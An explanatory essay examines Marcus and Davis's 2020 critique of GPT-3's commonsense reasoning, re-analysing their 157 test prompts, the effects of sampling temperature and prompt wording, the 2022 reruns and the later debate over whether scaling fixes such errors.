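# Marcus and Davis's "GPT-3, Bloviator" and the dispute over research access to OpenAI's model

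## What was GPT-3, and what did Marcus and Davis say about it?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, described it in May 2020, and it became the big AI story of that year. In August, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article for MIT Technology Review, that the model produced fluent English but had almost no grasp of the world. They also complained that OpenAI had not let them test it themselves.

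A user types some text, the prompt, and the model extends it with more text, the continuation. The model assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next (usually a short word or part of a longer one), given everything so far. The software picks one piece, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The model has no separate procedure for answering questions. If a prompt ends in a question, an answer follows only to the extent that answers tend to follow such questions in the training text. The model may also continue with another question or change the subject.

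A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each piece of text. At 0 it always picks the most likely next piece, so the same prompt should give the same continuation every time. At higher values it sometimes picks less likely pieces, which makes the prose livelier but also makes it wander more. If the model gives candidate *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of picking it is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. As *T* shrinks towards 0, the chance of picking the top-scoring candidate approaches 1.

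OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about ten times as many as any earlier model of the same general kind. Its training text was mostly web pages, 570 gigabytes after filtering, plus books and English Wikipedia. The researchers wanted to know whether making a model much larger would let it pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training, and on many tasks it did.

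GPT-3's prose caught the public's attention. Brown and colleagues gave around 80 Americans short news articles, some by journalists and some by GPT-3, and asked them to tell the two apart. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% when the machine-written articles came from a deliberately bad model. In July MIT Technology Review ran the headline *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, and by late August, according to Marcus and Davis, hundreds of outlets had covered the system. Marcus and Davis doubted some readers' view that its fluency was a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that reasons broadly, as people do, without separate training for each task.

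OpenAI's researchers had been fairly reserved on that question. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 sometimes contradicted itself or included irrelevant sentences, and that it had special difficulty with "common sense physics", such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. OpenAI had therefore already reported some of what Marcus and Davis went on to show, and the dispute was over what such failures mean.

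### The complaint about GPT-2

Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of two AI companies. Davis is a professor of computer science at the same university and wrote a book on commonsense reasoning, which means drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, bodies, people and time that most people reach without effort.

Seven months before the article, the online magazine The Gradient published Marcus's essay on GPT-3's predecessor, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020). Marcus acknowledged that GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences, kept to a topic and coped with typing errors. He then gave it very short stories to finish. GPT-2 gave a total of five trophies when one was added to two on a table, and 24 cookies when four plates held one each. It put keys left in a pub on "that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere", a continuation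 that the blogger Scott Alexander reprinted in *My Bet* (2022).

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told The New Yorker that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that comprehension is a matter of interpretation. He argued that guessing that a number comes next in the trophy sentence is useful, but is not the same as working out what has happened to the trophies. He concluded that GPT-2 "has no idea what it is talking about", a phrase that the subtitle of the GPT-3 article repeats almost word for word.

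*The Next Decade in AI*, a paper Marcus wrote in February 2020, shows more clearly what he thought was missing. He told GPT-2 that he had dropped his clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, then asked where they were. GPT-2 correctly answered with a place, but it gave the wrong one, "at my mom's house". He argued that to get this right, a system needs an internal model of the world that records what there is and where it is, and a way of updating that record as the story goes on. The clothes move to the cleaner's and nothing moves them afterwards, so they are still there.

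### The six examples

The article prints six prompts with GPT-3's continuations. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access to the model, ran them. According to the full list of 157 tests, which Marcus and Davis (2020) posted as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, he generated five of the six continuations at temperature 0 and the one about lemonade at 0.7.

In one of Marcus and Davis's prompts, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis commented that the model seemed to take grape juice for a poison, although many recipes on the web combine the two juices and Ocean Spray sells a blend. In their full list, the continuation goes on to a moral about knowing what you are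 drinking.

In one of Marcus and Davis's examples, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 suggested removing the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. Marcus and Davis found several confusions in this answer. People usually tip the table on its side or take off its legs. If they do need to remove a door, they take it off its hinges, and removing only the top half would not help anyway. A table saw is built into a workbench, so it cannot cut a door that is still standing. At the higher temperature setting, GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

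In one example, a defence lawyer finds a bad stain on their suit trousers on the morning of a court date, but has a clean and very stylish French couture bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, the lawyer wears the bathing suit to court, and a bailiff leads the way to the courtroom. Marcus and Davis objected that no lawyer would consider this and that a judge might well treat it as contempt. They suspected that the remark about the bathing suit being clean had led GPT-3 to choose it. The two runs on their list are identical up to "You decide that you should wear", so the decision to wear something was probably in the prompt and GPT-3 supplied the garment.

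Marcus and Davis reused, almost word for word, Marcus's February question about clothes at the dry cleaner's. GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis called this an evasion and a failure to keep track of where objects are. Still, a person might write that sentence after such a question, which was hardly true of GPT-2's answer.

Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which Janet and Penny are shopping for a present for Jack. Janet suggests a toy top, and Penny advises against it because Jack already has one. The prompt ended partway through Penny's next sentence, "He will". GPT-3 completed it with "get a top", then had Janet say that she would get him one. Marcus and Davis objected that the model had lost track of Penny's point within a single sentence. They wanted something like "make you take it back".

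The puzzle comes from Eugene Charniak's MIT doctoral thesis, *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension* (1972), which proposed answering questions about a story by relating it to background knowledge of the world. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, used a version with a kite in *Demons*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, to show how much a reader must supply. "Take it back" could mean take it back from Jack or return it to the shop, and a reader has to know how birthday presents work to tell which. Marcus and Davis's first wording ended with "He will make you", and GPT-3 added "a top". They thought their wording might be unfairly hard to complete and shortened the ending, though the shorter version also allows more possible continuations.

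In one prompt from "GPT-3, Bloviator", someone at a party stirs sour lemonade with a cigarette because there is no spoon, which turns out to be a bad idea. GPT-3 explained that "it kept falling on the floor", then wrote that an unidentified man founded the Cremation Association of North America. Marcus and Davis judged this a wrong prediction followed by irrelevant nonsense. At temperature 0, GPT-3 completed the same prompt with a cigarette butt stuck in the glass, which they accepted.

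### From the failures to the conclusion

Marcus and Davis attribute these results to what GPT-3 learns, which they argue is how people use words in relation to other words. They describe its output as a massive kind of cutting and pasting, with variations on text it has already seen. In their grape juice example, the prompt ends with a person who cannot smell the drink, is very thirsty and drinks it. Phrases like these, they say, often come just before somebody's death in the text that people write, so GPT-3 produces a likely continuation, "You are now dead." None of this depends on what grape juice is. An intelligent agent would instead ask whether the mixture was safe, and anyone who knows that both juices are ordinary drinks can answer that. In their view, GPT-3 never infers that grape juice is a drink, even though it has picked up word patterns consistent with its being one.

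Marcus and Davis's explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the output and did not report searching the training text for such phrases. It also fits poorly with their own comment on the example. Their suggestion that GPT-3 takes grape juice for a poison credits it with a false belief about the world, but they argue generally that it learns "correlations between words, and nothing more".

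Literal copying cannot fully explain GPT-3's output either. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 three-digit addition problems, with worked examples in the prompt, and it got 80% right. They searched the training text for the same problems and found 17. Marcus and Davis could answer that their account allowed for variations, and that addition follows a stricter pattern than dinner parties do. But "cutting and pasting" would then have to include much of what looks like calculation.

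The article quotes Summers-Stay, who compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character, has never left home, and knows the world only from books. Such an actor fakes whatever they don't know, so nobody should take medical advice from one playing a doctor. But an actor who has read that many books knows quite a lot about the world, so the comparison is more favorable to GPT-3 than the argument around it.

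To bloviate is to talk at length but say little. Marcus and Davis's title accuses GPT-3 of indifference to truth, which differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew that distinction in *On Bullshit*, and Marcus and Davis end by calling GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit". In September 2020, the Nautilus essay *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* applied Frankfurt's ideas to GPT-3.

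### Four separate claims

The article runs together four claims, and any of them could turn out true while another turned out false.

Marcus and Davis's plainest claim is that GPT-3 fails on these prompts, and the printed continuations support it directly. They judged the results themselves, and two of the six prompts gave acceptable results at the other temperature, but few readers would defend sawing the door as a sensible continuation.

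A much larger claim is that whole classes of reasoning, such as physical, social or psychological reasoning, stay hard for models of this kind. The examples support that claim only if they are representative of their class and the model fails on them for a shared reason. Marcus later distinguished individual failures from the general defect, in a reply that Scott Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022). He granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. On that view, a model could pass every test on the list and still have the defect, so the claim is hard to refute or establish with examples.

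Marcus and Davis got a correct answer about the grape juice by rewording the prompt as a multiple-choice question, but objected that a user has "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. One such pair of prompts is enough to show that wording matters. Whether the output is too unreliable to use depends on how often rewording changes the answer, and on whether users can learn to avoid the bad wordings or check the answers. This is a separate question from whether the model understands anything, since a system with some real understanding could still be too erratic to rely on.

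Marcus and Davis's last claim is a forecast that more data will not cure the problem, and it is the claim their six examples support least. They wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped "but only a bit". The number of parameters did grow about a hundredfold, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. Brown and colleagues also described the dataset as roughly two orders of magnitude larger, but GPT-2 had 40 gigabytes of text, so GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of web pages come to about 14 times as much. The results were mixed. GPT-3 still could not say where the dry cleaning was. But when Marcus had asked GPT-2 how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, it had answered seventeen. In Marcus and Davis's own list of examples, GPT-3 gives the correct answer, seven.

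Making a forecast from that record requires a reason to think the remaining errors will not be fixed in the same way. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who sides with Marcus and Davis, offers one in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, arguing that enormous training sets can at best compensate for the lack of a world model. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, read the same article and expected more data to help. He agreed that GPT-3 did not know what it was talking about, but thought its mistakes were linguistic ones that happened to correspond to factual errors.

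## What did the 157 tests show?

Marcus and Davis printed six failures in the article and linked to the complete list of tests. They graded 71 of the 157 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, but the article doesn't give these totals. They called a continuation a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly correct, or just about possible but obviously not the best.

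The tests use about 80 different prompts. Summers-Stay ran nearly all of them twice, once at temperature 0 and once with the settings he preferred for his own purposes, which were a temperature of 0.7, a "top_p" of 0.9 and a "frequency penalty" of 0.5. The top_p setting limits the choice of the next piece of text to the likeliest candidates, just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to 90%. The frequency penalty discourages repetition by lowering a candidate's score by 0.5 for each time it has already appeared, so a score of *z<sub>i</sub>* drops to *z<sub>i</sub>* − 0.5*c<sub>i</sub>* after *c<sub>i</sub>* appearances.

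Marcus and Davis sorted the prompts under nine headings, from biological reasoning to arithmetic. Some are a line or two long, like the one about frogs on a log. Others are passages of fiction by Thomas Mann or Laura Ingalls Wilder for GPT-3 to continue.

### Why the totals give no failure rate

Marcus and Davis call their totals "essentially meaningless". They wrote the prompts to be difficult for the language technology of the time, then tested them on the game AI Dungeon. They dropped every prompt that the game continued reasonably and kept no record of those prompts. The list also includes near-duplicates. The grape juice story accounts for four of the 70 failures, because they left out a word the first time and ran it again. Another eight come from a single scenario in which an astronaut watches eclipses from the Moon.

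AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types and a language model writes what happens next. Publishers Weekly (2020) reported that players could pay $10 a month for a version that used GPT-3. People without direct access to GPT-3 often tried it this way. Nick Walton, the game's creator, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), called the game "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general". To stop people using the game as a back door to OpenAI's model, the company behind the game had GPT-2 write the first continuation of any custom prompt. A version of GPT-3 that the company had trained further on text adventures wrote the rest.

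So if Marcus and Davis entered their prompts as custom stories and judged the first reply, they removed the prompts that GPT-2 could handle. They do not say how they entered the prompts, and they describe the game only as running on "some version of GPT-3".

When easy questions are removed from a test, models' scores on the rest depend on which model was used to filter them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models in turn to remove the easy questions from four standard language tests. They then scored all 18 models on the remaining questions. In one test, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models got 80 to 90% of these questions right before filtering. After the researchers filtered with their strongest model, none of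 the same models got more than 45%, and guessing would have got about a third. Scores fell especially far when the tested model and the filtering model shared the same base.

If AI Dungeon's replies came from GPT-3, Marcus and Davis had a filter of that kind, and GPT-3 probably did worse on their list than it would have on all the prompts they wrote. If the replies came from GPT-2, the effect was probably smaller.

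Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University, describes the extreme case in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). As long as a model makes any mistakes at all, he points out, somebody can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Absolute scores on such tests are therefore "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", though the tests can still help researchers find a model's limits. Marcus and Davis's list is a milder case, since they kept their prompts whether or not GPT-3 itself failed them.

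The missing record could make a large difference. At temperature 0, GPT-3 produced a failure or a flawed continuation for 34 of 82 prompts, or 41%. If Marcus and Davis had dropped another 82 prompts that GPT-3 would have handled well, the share across all the prompts would be 21%. If they had dropped 318 such prompts, it would be under 9%. Even these rates would cover only prompts that two experts meant to be hard, and the rates for text people ordinarily type might be quite different.

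The list shows that GPT-3 made mistakes of this sort and that two people could find dozens of them fairly quickly, since all the tests date from August 2020 and the article came out on the 22nd. Those mistakes are a decent reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice about mixing drinks. But Marcus and Davis also wrote that the model's comprehension of the world was "often seriously off", which is a claim about how frequently it erred.

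### Temperature 0 did much better

Marcus and Davis did not break their totals down by setting. Counting their verdicts entry by entry gives very different results for the two.

| Setting | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 82 | 48 (59%) | 29 (35%) | 5 (6%) |
| Summers-Stay's settings | 75 | 23 (31%) | 41 (55%) | 11 (15%) |

Seven prompts on the list ran only at temperature 0, although Marcus and Davis say nine. Of the 75 that ran at both temperature 0 and Summers-Stay's settings, 18 succeeded with both, 25 with neither, 27 only at temperature 0, and five only at Summers-Stay's settings. If the settings made no difference, a split as uneven as 27 to five would occur about once in 9,000 tries. This estimate is rough because it treats near-duplicates as separate prompts.

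Randomness is the obvious explanation, since one unlikely word early in a story can make a sensible continuation impossible. In one prompt, you have to move a sack of potatoes to get at the flour for your bread. At Summers-Stay's settings, GPT-3 had you move the potatoes and then discover that someone had stolen the butter. The frequency penalty, which discourages repeated words, may have made this worse, because a story about flour needs to keep using the word "flour".

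The grading also widened the gap. At temperature 0, GPT-3 tended to repeat the prompt or itself, and Marcus and Davis didn't count this against it because they thought repetition doesn't show a failure of understanding. They usually did penalize digressions, which were more common at the other settings. In their comments on at least six of the 41 failures at those settings, they accept that the continuation began correctly.

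Each result at Summers-Stay's settings also comes from a single run. Another run of the same prompt would probably produce different text, which might be judged differently, so one failure at those settings is weak evidence of how often GPT-3 would fail on that prompt.

GPT-3 succeeded on all five prompts about time at temperature 0 and on none of them at the other settings, where its output was partly random. Marcus and Davis wrote in the article that major problems were evident in every domain they tested. That is true of the list as a whole, but the problems with reasoning about time appeared only in the random runs.

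Marcus and Davis had firmly discouraged other researchers from using the list to measure progress. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) nevertheless used it for that purpose. It compared a newer GPT-3 at temperature 0.7 with the 2020 success rate of 45%, which combined the results from both settings. The closest match among the 2020 runs is the one at Summers-Stay's settings, which had a success rate of 31%.

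Of the six published examples, GPT-3 did better at the other setting only on the table and the cigarette, and the article printed the failed run for both. GPT-3 failed both times on the grape juice, the bathing suit and Jack's top, and it was given the dry cleaner's question only once. The article does not mention settings, so only readers who followed the link could learn that the other run had solved the table problem.

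Printing the run that failed is a reasonable way to show that a failure exists, and the link let anyone check. A single failed run is weaker evidence that GPT-3 had no idea how to get a table through a doorway.

### Disputable verdicts

Most of the verdicts are easy to accept, but some could have gone the other way. In one test, a restaurant has forgotten your spoon and you have tried to drink your soup with your eyeglasses. In GPT-3's continuation, you ask your neighbor to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, which seems strict when the prompt already describes stranger behavior. In another test, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education and Charlie acts as though it never happened. In GPT-3's continuation, Charlie is rude and Bob threatens to take action. Marcus and Davis failed that one too, asking, "What action could Bob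 take?", though he could ask for his money back.

Marcus and Davis sometimes graded similar answers differently. In one prompt, your belt breaks and you think of using a rubber band. GPT-3 continued that you don't have one, which they called a failure because the real problem is that a rubber band is too short. In another, your jeans have a hole in them on Valentine's Day in Cincinnati and you think of wearing shorts. At Summers-Stay's settings, GPT-3 continued that you have no clean ones. They called this a success, although by their own account the real problem is that shorts would be too cold. They also didn't count it against GPT-3 when a story jumped from Andrea and Hector on a beach to a stranger called Carla, but they failed a story that jumped from a cat to a pig.

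A typing error caused one failure. A prompt about choosing a jury had an extra space at the end, and GPT-3 produced muddled numbers. Without the space, it got the subtraction right. Marcus and Davis reported both runs and explained the cause, but the muddled run still counts among the 70 failures.

If every flawed continuation counted as a success, the rates would be 65% at temperature 0 and 45% at Summers-Stay's settings, so the difference between the settings does not depend on how strictly the borderline cases are graded. Results for single examples depend more on the grader's judgment. Phang and colleagues found that filtering out easy questions leaves a larger share of questions that human graders disagree on, and something similar may have happened here. Marcus and Davis do not report asking anyone else to grade the continuations.

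### Comparing similar prompts

Some of the near-duplicates are more useful than the totals because only one detail changes between them. At temperature 0, GPT-3 predicted that you would end up in the hospital after adding a teaspoon of bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant to your cranberry juice, and Marcus and Davis counted these as three successes. When the ingredient was a teaspoon of grape juice, GPT-3 predicted that you would die. It predicted harm for all four ingredients, and the worst harm for the only safe one, so the three successes look less like knowledge about bleach and more like the mistake about grape juice. This fits Marcus and Davis's explanation that the phrases around the ingredient produced the death, and it is better evidence for it than the grape juice example alone.

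Two prompts about mailing a china plate had a similar result. In the first, the plate is eight inches across, and the only box you have measures five inches by five by two. At temperature 0, GPT-3 continued that you will have to "pack the plate in a box that is too small", which Marcus and Davis marked as a failure. When they changed the box to twelve inches by twelve by four, GPT-3 repeated those words and added that you would need a lot of packing material to fill the empty space, which they marked as a success. But a box that is too small for a plate can't also leave a lot of empty space around it, so GPT-3's answer about the larger box seems at least as confused as its answer about the smaller one.

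GPT-3 did better on other groups of prompts. In several, someone stirs a drink with an unsuitable object. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that the pen started to melt in the hot coffee, the cookie crumbled in the lemonade and the paper napkin disintegrated. These outcomes suit the objects, though GPT-3 may have picked them up from similar sentences in its training text. It also gave each object a different outcome, which it had not done for the things in the cranberry juice.

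The most striking success was on a prompt about a walk to an island. A hotel keeper gives you long directions to a bridge and mentions that if you reach Gloucester, the town with the huge stone Masonic lodge, you have gone too far. On the way, you start thinking about your daughter's troubles at college and stop paying attention, then look up and see a five-story granite building with the sign "Order of the Masons: Lodge 575". GPT-3 continued that you are in Gloucester and have gone too far. The words were already in the prompt, but to use them there GPT-3 had to connect the granite building with the lodge in the directions, despite several unrelated sentences in between. It succeeded at both settings, and Marcus and Davis called the run at temperature 0 one of its more impressive successes. The newer version they tried in 2022 failed.

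Marcus and Davis were more guarded about a photograph supposedly showing Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, with Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. At temperature 0, GPT-3's output was that the photograph was a fake. They warned that this did not mean GPT-3 had compared the two dates, and suggested testing it on a range of similar problems to find out. Their caution is sensible, but it applies equally to the conclusions they drew from the failures, such as the grape juice test.

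## Did the failures lie in the model or in the prompts?

Many of GPT-3's defenders accepted that the continuations were odd but blamed the prompts. GPT-3 continues whatever text it is given, and most of these prompts don't indicate that they are tests of common sense. Someone who read one without any explanation might take it for the start of a joke or an account of a dream, in which case a sensible ending would be a poor guess at what comes next.

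The argument works well for the bathing suit. Writers don't usually mention how stylish a garment is and who gave it as a present unless somebody is about to wear it. The text already reads like a comic story, and in a comic story the lawyer wears the bathing suit to court. The argument works similarly for the grape juice, since a character who inspects a drink, can't smell it and swallows it anyway usually comes to harm.

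This is close to Marcus and Davis's own explanation, that GPT-3 predicted a death because of the words around the grape juice. The two sides disagree about whether that prediction was a mistake, since the defenders saw no reason to expect a program that continues stories to check whether a drink is safe. GPT-3's prediction of harm from all four things in the cranberry juice was therefore consistent with both views.

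The defenders also thought it naive to end a prompt with a question, as in the dry cleaner's example, and expect an answer. They recommended prompt design, which means wording a prompt so that the model does the intended task. Scott Alexander gives an example in *My Bet*, using a newer GPT-3. Marcus's old prompt about keys left in a pub ended with "My keys are now", and the model completed it with "in my purse". Alexander pointed out that the word "now" suggests the keys have moved. When he rewrote the problem as a question and answer, the model answered that the keys were on the table in the bar.

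Some of the failures are harder to blame on the prompts. Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a prompt in which you put 15 trophies on a shelf, sell five and add a new one, "leaving a total of". At temperature 0 it continued with 15, but the correct answer is 11. In another prompt, seven people go to a party, two get bored and two go out for beer. At both settings, GPT-3's continuation left only Amy and David there, omitting George. Neither prompt reads much like a joke, and both stop where the answer should go. If we also excused every strange continuation as a reasonable guess at a strange text, no continuation could be evidence against the model.

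### What a single success proves

The defenders' general rule was that a good continuation can prove that a model has some piece of knowledge, but a bad one can't prove that the knowledge is missing. Intelligence tests are roughly similar, since a sulking child can easily score low but hardly anyone scores high by accident.

The rule only works if lucky successes are rare. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a thread begun in 2020 on the forum LessWrong, contributors retested prompts from Marcus's essay on GPT-2, not from the later article. One of them set up the questions as an interview with Stephen Hawking. When the interviewer asked how many cookies there would be on three plates with one cookie each, GPT-3, answering as Hawking, said eight. It then wrote the interviewer's next line as well, politely disagreeing and giving the right answer, three. The contributor took this to show that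 GPT-3 knew more than its first answer showed.

Another contributor to *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* got a promising answer to a logic puzzle about invented words, then ran the puzzle several more times and got "a bunch of nonsense". The contributor still concluded that GPT-3 was capable of sophisticated logic. That seems too generous, because anyone who runs a prompt repeatedly and keeps the best result will eventually get a promising answer, even from a model that can't reason.

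Marcus and Davis expected "defenders of the faith" to raise the objection about wording, and they gave the multiple-choice version of the grape juice story as an example. In that prompt, they explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, told the story, and asked GPT-3 to choose between two options, dangerous or safe, and it chose safe.

Marcus and Davis's example is weaker evidence for the defenders than it looks, though, because a random guess between two options would be right half the time. Running the same prompt with bleach would have shown whether GPT-3 could tell the two mixtures apart, but Marcus and Davis don't report trying that.

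Marcus and Davis reply that users can't know which wording will work. This argument is strongest when the user doesn't know the answer either, because two wordings can produce conflicting answers and the user has no way to choose between them. A user who already knows that grape juice is harmless can keep rewording the prompt until GPT-3 gives that answer, but then the knowledge comes from the user.

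But this reply is about how often GPT-3 goes wrong with the prompts people actually write. The defenders were asking what the model has learned to do when given a suitable prompt, and the reply doesn't show that. Marcus and Davis had made claims about both. They said that readers can "never really trust" GPT-3's output, and that it has no sense at all of how words relate to the world. Successful rewording, if it isn't luck, counts against the claim about words and the world but doesn't affect the warning about trust.

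Their reply also understates what users can do. A user can try a wording on a hundred questions with known answers, see how often it works, and then use it on new ones. But a wording that helps with one kind of problem may do nothing for another. In 2022 many people were adding "Let's think step by step" to their prompts because it improved GPT-3's scores on a couple of well-known sets of problems. According to Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Davis got the phrase to fail on his first try. He asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so Sally's would be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

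Davis published more of these mistakes in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), which he described as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He left out about ten runs of one story that GPT-3 got right. The collection shows that mistakes were still easy to find in 2022, but not how common they were.

### The 2022 reruns

In *My Bet*, Alexander ran the six published failures on a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it at 4.5 out of 6. In the new continuations, the legs come off the dining table, the clothes are at the dry cleaner's, and cigarette ash makes the lemonade more bitter. In the grape juice story, you take a sip to find out whether the taste is ruined. Alexander gave half a point for the lawyer story, because the model wrote that a bathing suit is not normal court attire but then gave ways to excuse it. The model got no points for the story about Jack's present, where Penny says that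 since he has a top, "He will like a bottom."

Alexander credited the improvement to a bigger model, but OpenAI had also changed the training. It had trained the newer version further to follow requests and not only continue text, a process called instruction tuning. People wrote examples of good responses and ranked the model's own attempts, and OpenAI used both to adjust the model. This training makes a model more likely to answer a question instead of just continuing the text. That may be all that changed for the dry cleaner's prompt, as the defenders would have predicted. Instruction tuning also made the model more useful, because users no longer had to rewrite a question as text that an answer would naturally follow.

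Davis objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. If a model passes any given prompt half the time, retesting it on six prompts it failed will produce three passes on average, even though the model has not improved. It will pass four or more about a third of the time.

The objection is right in principle, but the example probably exaggerates the effect here. Five of the six original failures occurred at temperature 0, where rerunning the old model should have produced the same text. Changing the settings could still turn a failure into a success, as it did in 2020 for two of the five prompts tried at both settings. So 4.5 out of 6 looks like a real improvement on the six prompts, though smaller than a rise from zero.

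Davis and Marcus then reran the whole list, except for a few repeats, on the newer model. They marked 40 of the 80 prompts as successes, 32 as failures and eight as flawed. They agreed that the output was less bizarre and stuck to the subject better, but found "only a slight improvement" under strict grading.

On the six published examples, their results were almost the same as Alexander's. They marked the table, the cigarette and the dry cleaner's as successes, the grape juice as flawed and the lawyer as a failure. They also marked Jack's present as a failure, but they seem to have matched Alexander's prompt with the wrong version of the story. He used the version with the shorter ending, which GPT-3 continued with "like a book", and they marked that continuation as a success. With that success and half a point for the flawed answer, the total is again 4.5 out of 6.

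The "slight improvement" depends on comparing the newer model with the 2020 figure that mixed two settings. The newer model looks much better or somewhat worse depending on which of the older runs is used instead.

| Comparison | Successes in 2020 | Successes in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| As Davis and Marcus reported it | 71 of 157 (45%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| The 74 prompts that ran at 0.7 in both years | 23 (31%) | 37 (50%) |
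| The same 80 prompts, at 0 in 2020 and at 0.7 in 2022 | 48 (60%) | 40 (50%) |

The fairest of these comparisons uses the 74 prompts that ran at 0.7 both times. On those, the newer model gained 19 successes and lost five. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 150 tries. Retesting only the earlier failures, as Alexander's method does, would have found the 19 gains but none of the five losses.

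Davis and Marcus's main example of deterioration is weak. The older GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs on the log at temperature 0, while the newer one said five at temperature 0.7. A higher temperature makes the output more random, and that alone could explain the different answers.

Even with matching temperatures, the comparison is rough. The 2020 runs at 0.7 also had a frequency penalty and a narrower choice of words, while the 2022 runs used the website's default settings. Each prompt ran once per setting, and several prompts are near-duplicates. Filtering the prompts with AI Dungeon may also have selected ones that were especially hard for the older GPT-3.

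The grading also differed somewhat, and a failure in 2022 could be a much smaller mistake than the 2020 answer that suggested sawing a door in half. In 2020, an answer passed even though it put a china plate in a box that was both too small and full of empty space. In 2022, the model sensibly recommended packing material to keep the plate still, and Davis and Marcus marked the answer as flawed, perhaps because it repeated a few words of the prompt. They failed another answer that they called "fine except for the suggestion" that a diner with no spoon for the soup might ask for a fork.

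### The bet on GPT-4

Marcus saw "zero qualitative change" in the newer models. He offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find lots of failures in GPT-4's physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same design with more data.

Alexander turned the bet down because he expected Marcus to win. He had claimed only that particular mistakes tend to disappear with the next model, not that GPT-4 would make none. They would also have learned little from the bet, because two experts with a day to look could probably find plenty of failures whether the model failed once in ten prompts or once in a hundred. Marcus himself acknowledged that breaking GPT-4 might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one.

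Their underlying disagreement was about whether a lack of common sense is a matter of degree. Alexander had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right to GPT-3's 63%, and he asked whether she had a model of the world. He thought such a model might develop gradually out of simpler pattern-matching. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems like these. This prediction was more useful than the bet because it concerned how often a model fails, not whether anyone can make it fail.

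When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, one of Alexander's readers gave it all 15 prompts from his post, nine from Marcus's GPT-2 essay and the six from the GPT-3 article. The reader first asked for completions of no more than 50 words, and judged all the answers correct.

By then the prompts had been on the web for years, so GPT-4 might have learned the answers from its training text. Marcus had raised this possibility in 2022, noting that OpenAI kept its training data secret. Marcus and Davis had explained in their comments how to get the table through the doorway and what Penny should have said, and Alexander's post had printed good continuations with tick marks next to them. A model trained on those pages could have picked up quite a few of the answers, even though most pages that quote the prompts also quote GPT-3's bad continuations, which made some readers doubt that the exposure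 would matter.

The obvious way to check whether OpenAI had planted the answers is to change the wording or details of the prompts. Alexander did this in 2022, trying a similar example of his own alongside each of Marcus's, and found no sign of planting. In 2023, someone reported that GPT-4 did just as well on rephrased prompts, but had tried only a couple. Still, it would be odd for OpenAI to go to much trouble over six stories from a magazine article, and memorizing them wouldn't help with new versions unless the model could also adapt the answers.

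### How the claims stand in late 2026

Contamination can't explain success on problems that nobody had solved. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The model also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI.

Results like these are very hard to reconcile with the idea that language models learn only correlations between words, at least if that is supposed to limit what they can do. They are weaker evidence against Marcus and Davis's forecast that more data would not be enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, and reward them for getting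 it right. Since the method changed as well as the scale, Marcus and Davis could say that data alone didn't cause the speed-up. But in 2022 Marcus went further and called language models inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world unless they were combined with symbolic systems, which work by explicit rules. GPT-4's answers a year later already made that claim look doubtful for problems as simple as the ones in the article.

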